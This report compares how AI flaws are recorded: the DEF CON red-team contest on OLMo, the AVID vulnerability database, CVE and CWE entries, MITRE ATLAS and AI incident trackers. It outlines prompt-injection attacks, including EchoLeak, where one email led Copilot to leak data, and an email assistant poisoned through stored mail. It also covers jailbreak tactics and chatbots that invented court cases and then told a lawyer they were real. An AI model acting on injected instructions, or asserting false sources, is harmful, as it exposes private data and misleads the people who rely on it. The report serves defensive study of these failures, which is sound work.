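Ai2 had already ruled out legal advice in another document, which the participants had not seen. The panel then added a disclaimer to the model card. McGregor and colleagues argue that this makes responsible users much less likely to repeat the lawyers' mistakes, but give no evidence. The disclaimer could help a company choose a model for a legal product, but it doesn't help a lawyer who never reads the card. It also did not change how OLMo answered.

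The episode also showed the weakness of forbidding uses one at a time. Users may assume a use is safe until someone tests it and finds a problem. A developer could instead list the uses for which it has evidence of safety and treat everything else as unsupported. McGregor and colleagues think combining the two approaches is probably best, although a short list of approved uses would conflict with how language models are usually marketed, as general-purpose tools.

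### What the forms could not explain

McGregor and colleagues do not think the contest would have succeeded without conversations between testers and the panel. They organized the event in three months, with lightly modified software and little time to write instructions. The panel ended up running what they call "a submitter help desk", assisted by volunteers who took the testers' side.

Both prizewinners depended on face-to-face discussion. The written feedback listed the numbers Farley needed to add, but in person he could ask why a gap in a model card might count as a flaw. One reviewer persuaded him to spend half a day learning the software for a $500 report instead of arguing over a $50 one. Another of his reports was so unclear that the panel paid only after he explained it in person.

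Most of this advice could have been written down. Farley suggests that future contests provide a well-defined example report, and Longpre and colleagues later designed a flaw reporting system. It would be harder to write instructions for choosing a topic as Shea-Blymyer did. He attributes his choice partly to "AI risk awareness", a sense of which failures are likely to hurt people. The model card records the outcome in a brief disclaimer, and he explains some of the reasoning in his blog post.

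Conversations also take a lot of time. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* notes that the judges worked nonstop through the weekend, reviewing every report by hand. McGregor and colleagues suggest publishing a list of accepted reports, and perhaps rejected ones, during future contests. Testers could see what a good report looks like and whether someone had already found the same flaw, so the panel would spend less time explaining its standards and removing duplicates. McGregor and colleagues would eventually like a permanent public database, similar to the US government's National Vulnerability Database for software. However, a live list might encourage participants to copy the latest winning idea, which is a reason to pay only for the first report of a flaw.

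The panel needed specialist knowledge to judge some reports. It had to decide, for example, whether a chemical formula described a dangerous or illegal substance, and it had legal experts available to consult. It probably coped partly because most participants had similar backgrounds and submitted similar attacks. McGregor and colleagues recommend that a developer without the expertise to judge reports about a particular use should consider prohibiting that use.

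The panel also found that many reports reflected a problem in how the organisers had connected OLMo to WildGuard. The filter was supposed to guarantee a refusal when it detected a harmful request, but the contest's version sent the request back to OLMo with an added instruction to refuse, which OLMo could fail to follow. Participants could not see this, so they could not tell which component they had beaten. Their success rates describe the contest's setup and may be too high for a system with a stricter connection. Anyone merging these reports with others would need to know about this setup, because two identical transcripts could come from different faults.

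### Early warnings without statistics

Requiring systematic evidence can suppress early warnings, because the person who finds the first example of a pattern may lack the time or skill to produce a hundred more. Farley's report was unfinished when the contest ended because he had not counted the results. The panel also began requiring reports in English because its members struggled to judge answers in Japanese and Korean. Shea-Blymyer's first successful attack had used both languages, so the new rule excluded a type of attack that the panel already knew could work.

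The rate hardly matters for failures that are unacceptable even once, and Cattell and colleagues would accept a report of such a failure with a single sample. If a model gives someone accurate instructions for a weapon, an engineer should look into it before anyone has written 20 variants. The contest's rubric covered whether a report contradicted the model card but had no separate measure of how serious the harm would be.

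The panel's position is still understandable. It had two days to judge 200 reports, many of them jailbreaks that experts already knew about, and the $50 payments had begun to attract more. McGregor and colleagues recommend rewarding some single examples, within limits, while keeping the focus on systematic flaws. It might work better to separate discovery from proof. A developer could record every plausible example as a lead, investigate the most dangerous at once, and pay someone else to test the rest. In the contest, the same person usually had to do both jobs, so a good lead could easily go untested if the person who found it had no interest in statistics.

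### After the contest

The clearest result was the revised model card. McGregor and colleagues also expected the reports to improve the next versions of OLMo and WildGuard, but no public account seems to trace a particular report to a change in a later model. *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes a training method Ai2 published three months after the contest, bases its safety tests on two earlier research projects, including the one that produced WildGuard. Ai2 may have used the reports in other ways. Before the event, AI Village promised to publish every report, appeal, prompt and response, which would also let other developers build tests from them.

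The format made reuse difficult. According to AI Village's *Generative Red Team 3*, the findings from the first two contests were hard for developers to use at scale. Sven Cattell, who leads AI Village, gives one reason in *We Need to Integrate and Unify for AI Security*. A report can reveal a fault in the model, a missing warning on its card, or a gap in the tests behind the card's claims, and each requires a different correction. Cattell concludes that companies cannot handle all this by hand. He proposes a shared list of uses and restrictions, with standard tests for each. Developers could choose from this list when writing a card.

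The organisers had also assumed that the tests behind OLMo's card were accurate, but found that some gave false assurance. HarmBench, for instance, had gaps in its coverage of malicious code and copyright. This weakens comparisons such as Farley's, because the 90% refusal rate he set out to disprove was an estimate from an imperfect test. For the third contest, AI Village planned to pay participants for finding errors and omissions in the tests.

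## The AI Vulnerability Database and the software catalogues it follows

McGregor and colleagues hoped that reports like those from DEF CON would eventually go into a permanent public database. Volunteers had already started one, the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), whose first entries date from late 2022. AVID is a project of the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, an American non-profit. Its founder, Subho Majumdar, later co-wrote the paper that called red teaming without follow-up "a performative exercise". In *Introducing AVID v0.1*, Majumdar announced 13 vulnerabilities and five reports and promised that the database would grow quickly.

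AVID copied the most useful feature of the software catalogues, which is linking individual cases to their types. In 2026 it greatly increased the number of cases but stopped adding types.

### Two levels of record

An AVID report documents one occurrence of a failure, with evidence. An AVID vulnerability is a recurring failure mode, and can be linked to several reports.

The word "vulnerability" is misleading here for anyone from computer security. AVID's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* applies it to unintentional failures, such as demographic bias and poor-quality datasets, as well as to attacks.

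AVID's *Database* sorts reports into four types, from the least numerical evidence to the most.

| Type of report | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Issue | A judgement based on one example or a handful |
| Advisory | A judgement based on several incidents |
| Measurement | A numerical test, with its data and metric |
| Detection | A measurement that a threshold or statistical test marks as critical |

Most of the jailbreaks that the DEF CON panel rejected would have counted as Issues. Farley's report on altered prompts would have counted as at least a Measurement.

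### Gender bias in BERT, field by field

AVID's own example of the design is AVID-2022-V001, which concerns bert-base-uncased, a language model from Google that fills in missing words. AVID (2022) gives these details:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Description | Gender bias in sentence completion by bert-base-uncased |
| Details | The completions perpetuate negative social and professional stereotypes about women |
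| Reports | AVID-2022-R0001 and AVID-2022-R0003, both Detections |
| Risk domain and subcategory | Ethics; group fairness (E0101) |
| Lifecycle stage | Evaluation (L05) |
| Developer | Blank |
| Deployer | Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models |
| Artifact | The model bert-base-uncased |
| Vulnerability class | Evaluation of a language model |
| Credits | Harry Saini of AVID and Sasha Luccioni of Hugging Face |
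| Published and last modified | 23 December 2022 |

The two reports use different tests. R0001 uses the HONEST score, which measures how often a model completes a sentence with a hurtful word. Nozza, Bianchi and Hovy introduced the score in *HONEST*, using sentence templates and a list of hurtful words, and the models they tested produced one 4.3% of the time. R0003 uses WinoBias, a set of sentences about people's professions in which the model has to fill in the pronouns. The main advantage of putting several reports under one vulnerability is that a quirk in one set of sentences could explain one bad result but is unlikely to explain both.

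The records contain little of the evidence. Majumdar had promised "full-fidelity information", including measurements, but the R0003 entry from AVID (2022) calls bert-base-uncased "significantly biased" without giving a score, a sample size or the threshold that made the result a Detection. The entry names and links to the two datasets, so a reader can repeat the test. Repeating it is easier than with most chatbots because anyone can download the model and be sure of having the right version.

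AVID's documentation mistakenly lists R0002, along with R0001, as a report under V001. R0002 applies the HONEST test to another model, xlm-roberta-base, which has its own vulnerability, V002, with the same title as V001 except for the model's name. AVID thus combined different tests of one model into a single vulnerability, but kept the same bias in different models separate. There is a case for this, since each developer has to correct its own model. But no entry covers gender bias in models of this kind, so someone choosing a third model would have to notice the pattern for themselves.

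V001 is also better documented than most. By the end of 2023, AVID listed 40 vulnerabilities and only eight reports. Many of the vulnerabilities are single incidents, such as "Security Robot Drowns Itself in a Fountain" and a fatal crash involving an Uber self-driving car. Their titles don't indicate what might recur.

AVID sometimes generalised from individual reports. One early report found that ChatGPT attributed papers to the wrong authors. The matching vulnerability seems to be V026, which describes ChatGPT generating "false or incomplete references to scientific literature". That description also covers invented titles and journals, which the report's title does not mention.

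### Three domains and six stages

AVID classified every record with its own taxonomy, which has two views. The effect view is for auditors and divides failures into Security, Ethics and Performance, each with categories and subcategories. The lifecycle view is for developers and has six stages, taken from a standard data-mining process. AVID's *Taxonomy Library* lists them as business understanding, data understanding, data preparation, model development, evaluation and deployment.

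The Ethics and Performance domains cover failures that a security catalogue would exclude, such as the shop chatbot that gives worse answers to customers with foreign names. The lifecycle labels are harder to use. AVID assigned V001 to the evaluation stage, presumably where the testers found the bias, but a developer who wanted to remove the bias would probably start with the training text, two or three stages earlier.

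### The 2026 rebuild

AVID lists no reports for 2024 and only 25 for 2025. In March 2026, Majumdar's *What's New in AVID* announced a rebuilt database with 277 new reports and a narrower scope. The database now covers only general-purpose AI, meaning openly available generative models, commercial assistants and programming interfaces, developer tools, and finished applications and agents. AVID once included face-recognition locks and teacher-evaluation algorithms, but these would no longer qualify. Older records remain as "legacy entries".

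The new reports came mostly from other people's collections:

- CVE records for software used to build AI systems, including a group about the AI agent OpenClaw
- results from garak, a scanner that sends a language model batches of prepared tests called probes
- results from Inspect, the testing software that Farley used at DEF CON
- jailbreaks from 0DIN, Mozilla's programme for collecting flaws in AI systems
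- a few failures reported by the companies Wiz, The Browser Company and Mindgard

Almost all of AVID's early contributors found its long form a nuisance, according to Majumdar. The new software fills in the fields automatically. It can import CVE records, MITRE case studies and test results, and an AI agent can draft a complete report from a single web address. According to garak's *Reporting hits*, the scanner also has its own program for building AVID reports.

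Automation removed the work of recording findings, and the number of reports rose accordingly. One garak scan of Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, accounts for 88 reports, one for each probe. By 17 March, AVID's numbering for 2026 had reached 709. Not every report records a failure, because AVID classes the garak results as Measurements, and a measurement can show that a model did well. A reader has to open each report to see which it is. An agent that drafts a report from a web page also cannot include the tester's failed attempts or hunches if the page leaves them out.

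The rebuild also made AVID's taxonomy just one of several in a library. Users can label the same report with AVID's categories, MITRE's attack techniques, severity scores from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), or a list of their own. Majumdar's reason is that security teams, policy teams and engineers think in different categories. The kettle refund could appear under fraud for one reader and under payment tools for another, but someone still has to apply each set of labels to each report.

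### Reports with no vulnerability above them

Majumdar also announced that AVID would add no new vulnerabilities "for the time being", because the field had yet to agree on what an AI vulnerability is and AVID wanted to work out a definition with other organisations first. By then, the list had already gone two years without a new vulnerability. In late March 2026 the newest one was still from 2023, and AVID does not appear to have announced a change since.

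This removed AVID's method of deduplication. AVID had promised contributors that its team would review each report and add it to a new or existing vulnerability. New reports now stay separate, and the effects are visible in the list.

For example, language models sometimes recommend software packages that do not exist, and an attacker can publish malicious code under the invented name. garak tests for this in seven programming languages, so AVID has seven reports on it for Kimi K2 and seven more for a model from Essential AI. An engineer would probably say all fourteen reports concern one failure mode.

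The jailbreaks are harder to sort. The 2026 list includes the tactics "Story Teller", "Screenplay Deception", "Show Character Role-Playing" and "Choose Your Own Adventure", whose names all suggest fiction, like the story in the kettle example. A developer could address them together if they exploit the same weakness, but merging them would hide the difference if one works for another reason. We can't tell from the names alone whether they share a weakness, and AVID currently has no level at which to record the answer.

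Two OpenClaw reports imported from CVE records, R0241 and R0243, have identical titles but different CVE numbers. They could describe two separate faults or the same fault twice.

Keeping reports apart is a reasonable choice while definitions are unsettled. If AVID wrongly merged two reports, users might never learn that the reports had differed, whereas anyone can group separate reports later. The CVE rules default to merging when in doubt, but CVE assigners can usually ask whether one code fix would resolve both problems.

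AVID could still group its reports without settling the disagreement over what "vulnerability" means. It already describes its upper level as recurring failure modes, and could use that name instead. It would also have to decide what belongs at each level. AVID originally compared its vulnerabilities to CVE records, but the rebuilt database files CVE records as reports. That fits a view in which a CVE number identifies one fault in one product and the failure mode belongs at the level above.

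### EchoLeak's CVE record

The record of EchoLeak, a well-known AI attack, shows how much a CVE number preserves. In January 2025, the security company Aim Labs told Microsoft about a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to a company's emails and documents. The attack used prompt injection, in which a model treats an attacker's text as an instruction. Reddy and Gujral describe in *EchoLeak* how a single email could make Copilot send private data to an outsider without the recipient clicking on anything. The attack had to get past several of Microsoft's defences in turn.

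Microsoft published the weakness as CVE-2025-32711 in June 2025. GCVE (2025), a public catalogue that republishes CVE records, shows the November 2026 version of the record. That version still describes the weakness in one sentence, which states that "Ai command injection in M365 Copilot" lets an unauthorised attacker obtain information over a network.

The other fields add more than the description does, naming the product and linking to accounts by Microsoft and Aim Labs. They also indicate that the attack needs no action by the user and that an attacker could automate it. The US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no known exploitation. But the record does not mention email or the defences that failed. It has no transcript, success rate or model version, and the product version field contains only a dash. Someone who wanted to test a rival assistant for the same weakness would have to read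 the linked accounts, and would lack the necessary details if those accounts disappeared.

Experts also disagreed about EchoLeak's severity. Microsoft rated it 9.3 out of 10, and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Microsoft's rating assumes that the attack reaches beyond the vulnerable component and can alter some data, while the lower rating assumes neither. Neither rater gives an explanation beyond the scoring system's codes, so readers can't tell why they differ.

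Copying introduced further errors. OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) carries the notice "No vendor fix or workaround currently provided". But Microsoft's severity codes indicate an official fix, and the programmer Simon Willison wrote in 2025 that the company had finished rolling one out.

Two later Copilot records contain even less. *CVE-2025-53787* (2025) and *CVE-2025-53774* (2025), both from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, have the same publication date and weakness type, and both describe the problem only as an "Information Disclosure Vulnerability" in Copilot's BizChat. They differ only in their CVE numbers and severity scores (8.2 and 6.5). Microsoft presumably had a reason for treating them as two problems, but the records don't give it, so an outside tester who finds a leak in BizChat cannot tell whether it is one of these or something new.

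### A type for prompt injection

CWE, the list of weakness types, should connect EchoLeak to similar cases. Since November 2024 it has included a type for prompt injection, CWE-1427. This type covers products that build prompts from outside data in a way that prevents the model from distinguishing users' input from developers' instructions.

MITRE's *CWE-1427* preserves the general lesson well. It describes the cause, possible consequences and several remedies, and advises developers to run each test several times and repeat it whenever the model changes. In one example, a visitor to a website enters the numbers of two weaknesses, and the site asks a chatbot to explain the difference between them. A visitor adds a request for a pirate's poem about parrots, and the chatbot writes one. The suggested fix is to accept only properly formatted numbers.

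This works because the website needs only two numbers from its visitors. Copilot, however, has to read emails, which can contain any text. MITRE rates cleaning user input as a highly effective remedy, but also explains that a model often has no way to recognise a malicious instruction. The high rating seems justified for the website but doubtful for an assistant that reads email.

Microsoft first assigned EchoLeak to CWE-77, command injection, rather than to its subtype CWE-1427. In February 2026, according to OpenCVE's change history, it switched to CWE-74, an even broader category that covers all kinds of injection.

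Microsoft's choice is defensible because EchoLeak was an indirect prompt injection, in which the malicious text comes from a third party, and MITRE notes that jailbreaks and indirect injections may belong under another type. But a broad category is much less useful for finding similar cases. A reader who looks up CWE-1427 for examples of prompt injection will miss EchoLeak, one of the most famous.

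The reader will also find few others. GCVE's *CWE-1427* lists 19 CVE records, the latest from October 2026, a tiny fraction of the CVE numbers that assigners issue each year. This total is a poor measure of how common prompt injection is if assigners file it elsewhere. Some entries may also be misfiled. vuln.today's *CWE-1427* includes a flaw in a Johnson Controls installation program, but the flaw's description is about the order in which the program looks for files and does not mention a language model.

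### Attacks in order

MITRE's ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, includes the sequence of events that CVE records lack. It describes attacks using tactics, which are the attacker's immediate aims, and techniques, which are ways of achieving them. Each case study is a series of numbered steps, each with a tactic and a technique.

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) includes an experiment much like EchoLeak, in which researchers sent a malicious email to an AI email assistant. It lists the attack in seven steps. The researchers first test prompts on the model behind the assistant, then send the email, which the assistant stores. When the assistant later retrieves the email to draft a reply, its behaviour changes and it leaks personal data. Because the steps are in order, a defender can see several places to intervene, for example by keeping strangers' emails out of the stored data or by checking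 what the assistant sends.

ATLAS can also record some of an attacker's reasoning. One case concerns MathGPT, an application that solved math problems by having the model GPT-3 write code. AVID also lists this case, as a vulnerability from 2023. According to ATLAS, the attacker tried various prompts, studied the answers and began to suspect that the application was running whatever code GPT-3 wrote, which led to the later steps of the attack. Another tester could try the same idea on a different application, even if none of the original prompts worked there.

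These case studies describe attacks that succeeded, but not how often they did. They also cover only deliberate attacks, so ATLAS would not include gender bias in BERT. This restriction is AVID's stated reason for existing alongside ATLAS.

### RAND's 31 classes

Willison pointed out in 2025 that researchers had already found the pattern behind EchoLeak in a dozen products. He calls it the "lethal trifecta": a system has access to private data, reads text that an attacker can influence, and can send data out. Microsoft's fix closed one route in one product, but the next assistant with all three features will have the same problem.

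Alhajjar and colleagues, at the American research institute RAND, tried to classify weaknesses of this more lasting kind. Their framework, published in July 2026, sets out what can go wrong in each part of a generative AI system. It covers the training data, the splitting of text into units, the layers of the model and the interfaces people use. It contains 31 classes of vulnerability, most of them fundamentally different from ordinary software flaws.

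They rate training data as the greatest overall risk, since poisoned data can affect every system built on the model. They also consider the places where outside text enters to be major points of exposure. EchoLeak and the experiment on the email assistant would presumably belong there.

The researchers judge that many of these vulnerabilities can be only partly patched because they come from how models learn. Such weaknesses can persist across versions, and developers have to manage them by limiting what the system may do, checking where data comes from, and monitoring. A catalogue entry would therefore be more useful if it gave the attack's success rate before and after each remedy instead of just "fixed" or "not fixed". Testers would have to update the entry for new versions and use tests that allow for chance, which the RAND team recommends.

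Sorting by component could supply AVID's missing upper level. It would group reports of attacks that exploited the same part of a system in the same way, even if testers had worded the attacks differently. But the framework is about security, so V001 and much of AVID's Ethics domain would need another way of sorting. Outsiders also often cannot identify the component at fault, as happened at DEF CON.

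Four months after AVID stopped creating vulnerability entries for lack of an agreed definition, Alhajjar and colleagues called for clear criteria for classifying AI weaknesses and adding them to existing vulnerability systems.

### Should a jailbreak get a CVE number?

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues for treating jailbreaks like other security problems. It describes them as the AI equivalent of exploiting a vulnerability. It also argues that, because nobody expects to eliminate jailbreaks, organisations need a standard measure of severity to decide which to deal with first.

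A public number would also let customers ask a supplier whether a particular jailbreak affected its product, and let testers check whether someone had already reported it. Companies would find it harder to ignore a problem that had a public record.

NVIDIA, by contrast, argues that a model under attack is often "behaving as expected". For instance, a model may reveal parts of its training data because it memorised them during ordinary training. NVIDIA would assign the CVE number to the surrounding system, because that is where its proposed remedies, such as monitoring users' queries, apply. The huge variety of possible jailbreak prompts and the CVE rules' advice on imperfect detection methods are also arguments against assigning CVE numbers.

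Some practical objections have become weaker. The CVE system can accommodate a model that runs only on its developer's computers and has no public version, since it already has a tag for products that exist only as a hosted service. EchoLeak's record carries this tag and lists no version, which makes the record less informative.

NVIDIA's argument also depends on whose expectations count. People expect occasional mistakes from any language model. But if a developer publicly claims that its model refuses to help with weapons, and one simple method reliably gets past the refusal, the model is not behaving as its developer said it would. The DEF CON panel accepted reports on roughly this basis. Giving such a failure a number seems justified if the tester has shown a pattern and the developer could do something about it.

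In software, a single vulnerability can be exploited in many ways, and the CVE number goes to the vulnerability. By analogy, a hundred rewordings of a jailbreak should share one number, which belongs to the weakness they all use. Whoever assigns the numbers would then need a way to recognise that weakness, which is the same problem AVID faces.

Under the CVE Program's rules, each organisation that assigns CVE numbers decides which vulnerabilities it covers, and suppliers often cover only their own products. OpenAI has its own assignment process and can credit or pay people who report problems. Two developers could therefore disagree about whether the same jailbreak is a vulnerability. The CVE Program's newer *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* is for AI companies that discover vulnerabilities at large scale, and it does not address that question.

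The difficulty is greatest for jailbreaks that work on several companies' models. CVE gives one number to a flaw in code that several products share, but these models may have no code in common. Most of the jailbreaks AVID added in 2026 are of this kind, with titles beginning "Multiple Model". AVID's report numbers are a workable substitute for now, because anyone can refer to the "Story Teller" jailbreak as AVID-2026-R0076, whichever model they are testing, without first deciding whether it is a vulnerability.

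## The AI Incident Database and the invented court citations

The AI Incident Database (AIID) assigns public numbers to AI failures that have caused or nearly caused harm, to help others avoid repeating them. It opened to the public in November 2020. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, counted more than 750 incidents, drawn from over 3,000 news stories and other public documents. By late 2026 the incident numbers had passed 1,850.

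Two well-known entries in the AI Incident Database concern invented case law. *Incident 541* involves Roberto Mata's lawsuit against the airline Avianca. His lawyer, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT for research, and the resulting brief cited at least six court cases that did not exist. The judge fined the lawyers in June 2023. In *Incident 623*, Donald Trump's former lawyer Michael Cohen used Google's chatbot Bard to find cases supporting an early end to his supervised release, and his lawyer unknowingly filed cases that Bard had invented. The judge declined to punish Cohen.

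Nobody was attacking either chatbot. In their account of the DEF CON contest, McGregor and colleagues ask whether such incidents are the expected result of a known failure rate or signs of a deeper problem that the developer should investigate and disclose. Press reports rarely contain the details an engineer needs to answer that question.

### How a news story becomes an incident

Members of the public can submit stories to the AIID. According to *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), the submitter fills in a form with the story's web address, title, author, date and full text, and adds the incident number if the story is about an event already in the database. The AIID calls each story a "report", and an incident can have any number of reports.

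Editors reviewing a new incident look for a specific event, an identifiable AI system, and harm or near harm that the system helped cause. They ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. At least one source has to support the essential facts, but the editors do not investigate every claim themselves. They then write a title and a short description, choose a date, and name the system, its developer, whoever used it and whoever it harmed.

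An invented citation becomes an incident once it enters legal work with real consequences, such as a court filing. If a lawyer catches it in a private draft, it is normally a product error or an "issue", the AIID's term for a hazard that has not yet led to a known harmful event.

The same rule excludes most red-team findings. When Shea-Blymyer got OLMo to describe nonexistent laws at DEF CON, no court or client relied on the answers, so his finding would count as an issue at most. Someone who searches only the incidents would miss it, even though it involves much the same failure as the Mata case.

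### Fifty-eight articles, one event

A later story about the same event becomes another report under the existing incident, even if it describes a new fine, apology or investigation. Incident 541 has 58 reports and Incident 623 has 12. Grouping reports this way prevents heavy press coverage from looking like many failures, and it lets later reports correct earlier ones. The first article under Incident 623, from Newsweek, linked the false citations to ChatGPT. Later articles reported that Cohen had admitted using Bard.

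False citations in different lawsuits are separate events. Incidents 541 and 623, together with those on the AI Incident Database's *Judicial integrity* and *Courts* pages, include at least 30 about false citations or quotations in legal documents. They come from countries including Norway, South Africa, Estonia and India. Most could be examples of a single failure mode, in which a language model invents a legal source and someone relies on it without checking.

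A vulnerability database is meant to merge reports by cause instead. Under AVID's original design, these incidents could have been reports under one vulnerability, or under one for each model. Merging by cause would suit an engineer looking for something to fix, but it is harder to do from outside. A newspaper reader can usually tell whether two articles are about the same lawsuit, but not whether two chatbots failed for the same reason. Merging by event also preserves details of who suffered and how the court responded, but it makes the number of incidents a poor guide to the number of distinct problems.

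Editors also need judgement to decide where one event ends. Incident 1252 combines AI errors from two federal courts, one in New Jersey and one in Mississippi. Paeth and colleagues give a harder example from the Netherlands, where a discriminatory algorithm contributed to false accusations of benefit fraud against many families. This could count as one incident or as a separate incident for each family.

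### Variants that nobody has added

The AIID can group repeated failures as variants. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) defines a variant as an incident that has the same causes and AI system as a known incident and produces similar harms. Editors can attach a variant to the original incident instead of writing a new record. The first variant of the Mata case would be numbered AIID:541.1.

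Variants were meant to save editors' time and help with testing. In their blog post on the proposal, McGregor, Paeth and Lam said they hoped to assemble large datasets of inputs that had led to harm, which developers could use in safety tests. A variant doesn't need press coverage, so a user could submit an example directly. This would bring the AIID closer to a collection of red-team transcripts.

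Neither Incident 541 nor Incident 623 lists any variants. Cohen's case does not qualify as a variant of Mata's because Bard and ChatGPT are different systems. Incidents 1138 and 1196, from South Africa and Alabama, both involve ChatGPT and look like better candidates, but each has its own number. The editors' guide allows separate numbers when merging incidents would hide differences in the people, places or official responses.

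The guide also advises against using variants when either system is unknown, as it often is in legal cases. Even a shared name is weak evidence that two systems are the same. Atherton and McGregor warn that a product can change substantially while keeping its brand name, so two lawyers who used "ChatGPT" in different years may have used very different models.

Editors can also link incidents without calling them variants, and they have linked Cohen's case to Mata's. Software that compares the wording of incidents suggested three others for Cohen's case: two wrongful arrests involving facial recognition and a fatal Tesla crash. None of the three involves a chatbot inventing a source, so the software may have matched the legal vocabulary.

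### Incomplete labels

Taxonomies could reveal patterns across separate incidents, but Paeth and colleagues report that, as of 2024, each of the AIID's two main taxonomies had labels for only a minority of its incidents. CSET's taxonomy, which classifies harms, covered 214 incidents, under 30% of the total. The Goals, Methods, and Failures taxonomy, which classifies causes, covered 188, about a quarter.

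The second would be more useful to an engineer because it connects a system's purpose and methods to the technical causes of its failure. Annotators mark each label as known or potential, quote the relevant text and explain their reasoning, so a later reader can distinguish a documented cause from an expert's guess.

Neither taxonomy has been applied to incidents 541 and 623, which have only machine-assigned labels from an MIT taxonomy of AI risks. Both incidents have the same labels: false or misleading information, unintentional, after deployment, with AI as the main cause. These labels connect the two cases, but "false or misleading information" also covers many failures that have nothing to do with courts. Naming AI as the main cause also leaves out the lawyers' failure to check the citations.

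Human labels have problems too, because annotators using CSET's taxonomy disagreed with one another even after its creators had refined the definitions and examples. Paeth and colleagues attribute this partly to the annotators' different cultural and personal experiences. They give no figure for the level of agreement, so it is unclear how much a comparison based on these labels would depend on who assigned them.

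### What an engineer can learn from the press

Press reports describe real damage, which most red-team transcripts lack, but they usually leave out the details needed to reproduce the failure.

The description of Incident 541 names ChatGPT but not the model version. In other incidents, even the use of AI is uncertain. Incident 1813 concerns a London barrister who cited five apparently fictitious cases and denied using generative AI. The court considered AI use one of two possible explanations.

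Only fragments of the prompts survive. According to one article stored under Incident 541, Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether the cases it had given him were real, and it said they were. When he asked for its source, it apologised for "the confusion earlier" and said that one of the cases was in the legal databases Westlaw and LexisNexis. A tester could ask a model about cases it has invented and measure how often it admits the mistake, but the article does not include enough of the conversation to reproduce the original failure.

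An incident also gives no failure rate, because nobody has counted the similar requests that caused no trouble. An article from The Hill, stored under Incident 623, describes a study in which language models gave false legal information 69% to 88% of the time. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study that found rates of 17% to 33% for specialised legal research tools that look up documents before answering. The difference measures the benefit of looking up documents only if the two studies used comparable questions and definitions. The chance that a false citation will reach a judge also depends on whether the lawyer checks it, so neither range measures that chance.

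These rates help answer McGregor and colleagues' question. If a model often invents legal information, errors like those in the Mata case are to be expected, and users needed to know about the risk. The DEF CON panel's disclaimer about using OLMo for legal advice was a response to this kind of problem.

Press reports are also good evidence of what users believed. Cohen thought Bard was a "super-charged search engine", according to the ABA Journal's *Fake citations in legal brief were generated by Google Bard AI program*. Schwartz told the court he had not known that ChatGPT's answers could be false. A transcript might not reveal either misunderstanding. Both suggest remedies outside the model, such as clearer warnings or an automatic check of every citation against a legal database.

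### More than 1,500 cases

The fullest count of invented citations comes from Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a specialised tracker that collects legal decisions from around the world in cases where generative AI produced false content. eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucination Cases* (2025) reported 149 cases in the tracker in June 2025. A year later, TinyApps' *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026) gave a total of 1,545.

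This tenfold increase could reflect more lawyers using AI, judges getting better at spotting false citations, or Charlotin finding more of the decisions, so it does not show that models became ten times worse. The tracker omits false citations that nobody noticed and those that lawyers corrected before any court decision. It includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed.

The 30 or so incidents identified above equal about 2% of the tracker's total. This is only a rough estimate of the AIID's coverage, because the AIID may hold other cases and the two collections have different rules and dates. The AIID's editors do not aim for a complete census, and Atherton and McGregor warn that prominent companies, wealthy countries and English-language news are likely to be overrepresented. They advise researchers not to treat incident counts as safety rates.

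eDiscovery Today points out that the tracker includes a ruling issued eight days before the famous one in Mata. The earlier ruling involved a plaintiff without a lawyer who had cited several fake cases, apparently generated by AI.

Charlotin's records are more useful than a general incident label because they distinguish between types of error. A citation may refer to a case that does not exist, misquote a real one or misrepresent what it decided. A search of a legal database can catch an invented case, but catching a misrepresented one means comparing the lawyer's claim with the judgment. The tracker also records which AI tool was used, though Charlotin often has to enter "Implied" or "Unidentified".

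Charlotin has used the collection to develop PelAIkan, an automated checker that looks for false references in legal documents. This reuse did not require the original prompts. The checker examines the finished document, so it can work whichever model wrote it.

Publicity alone did not stop the failures. Willison recalled in May 2025 that he had expected the Mata story to "inoculate a lot of lawyers" against similar mistakes. By then the tracker listed 116 cases from 12 countries, including 20 cases from that month. The story may still have prevented some errors, but the tracker records only failures, so it can't be used to count them.

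### The OECD's monitor and AIAAIC

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. Its software collects and classifies news stories, summarises them, and generates an explanation of why each one counts as an incident or a hazard. The explanation in the OECD's *Utah Lawyer Sanctioned for AI-Generated False Legal Citations* (2025) is that the court's sanctions made the harm real rather than potential.

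Automation makes it easier to cover many stories, but the entries vary in scope. The Utah entry concerns one lawyer, while OECD's *US Lawyers Sanctioned for Submitting AI-Generated Fake Legal Citations* (2025) covers lawyers from several states, including California and New Jersey. OECD's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Practice Lead to Court Sanctions and Fines* (2025) covers the whole US trend. Counting these as three incidents would mix a single event with summaries of many, and could count some cases twice.

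The dates also differ. The AIID dates Cohen's case to December 2023, when the false citations came to light. OECD's *Michael Cohen Submits AI-Generated Fake Legal Citations in Court Filing* (2024) dates it to March 2024, when the judge declined to punish him. Researchers who used the two sources to study monthly trends would therefore place the same failure in different years.

AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) is another collection based on public reports, and it covers controversies as well as incidents. All three repositories also accept submissions, and Longpre and colleagues compared their submission forms.

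| | AIID | OECD monitor | AIAAIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main source | Public reports, mostly news | News collected automatically | Public reports |
| Grouping | Editors group reports by event | Entries cover single events or several related cases | Incidents and controversies |
| Categories | Several outside taxonomies, unevenly applied | Its own taxonomy of harms | Its own taxonomy of harms |
| Questions on the form | 19, of which 7 are required | 29, of which 7 are required | 10, of which 9 are required |
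| Accepts anonymous submissions | Yes | No | No |
| Shares or coordinates reports with other organisations | No | Yes | No |

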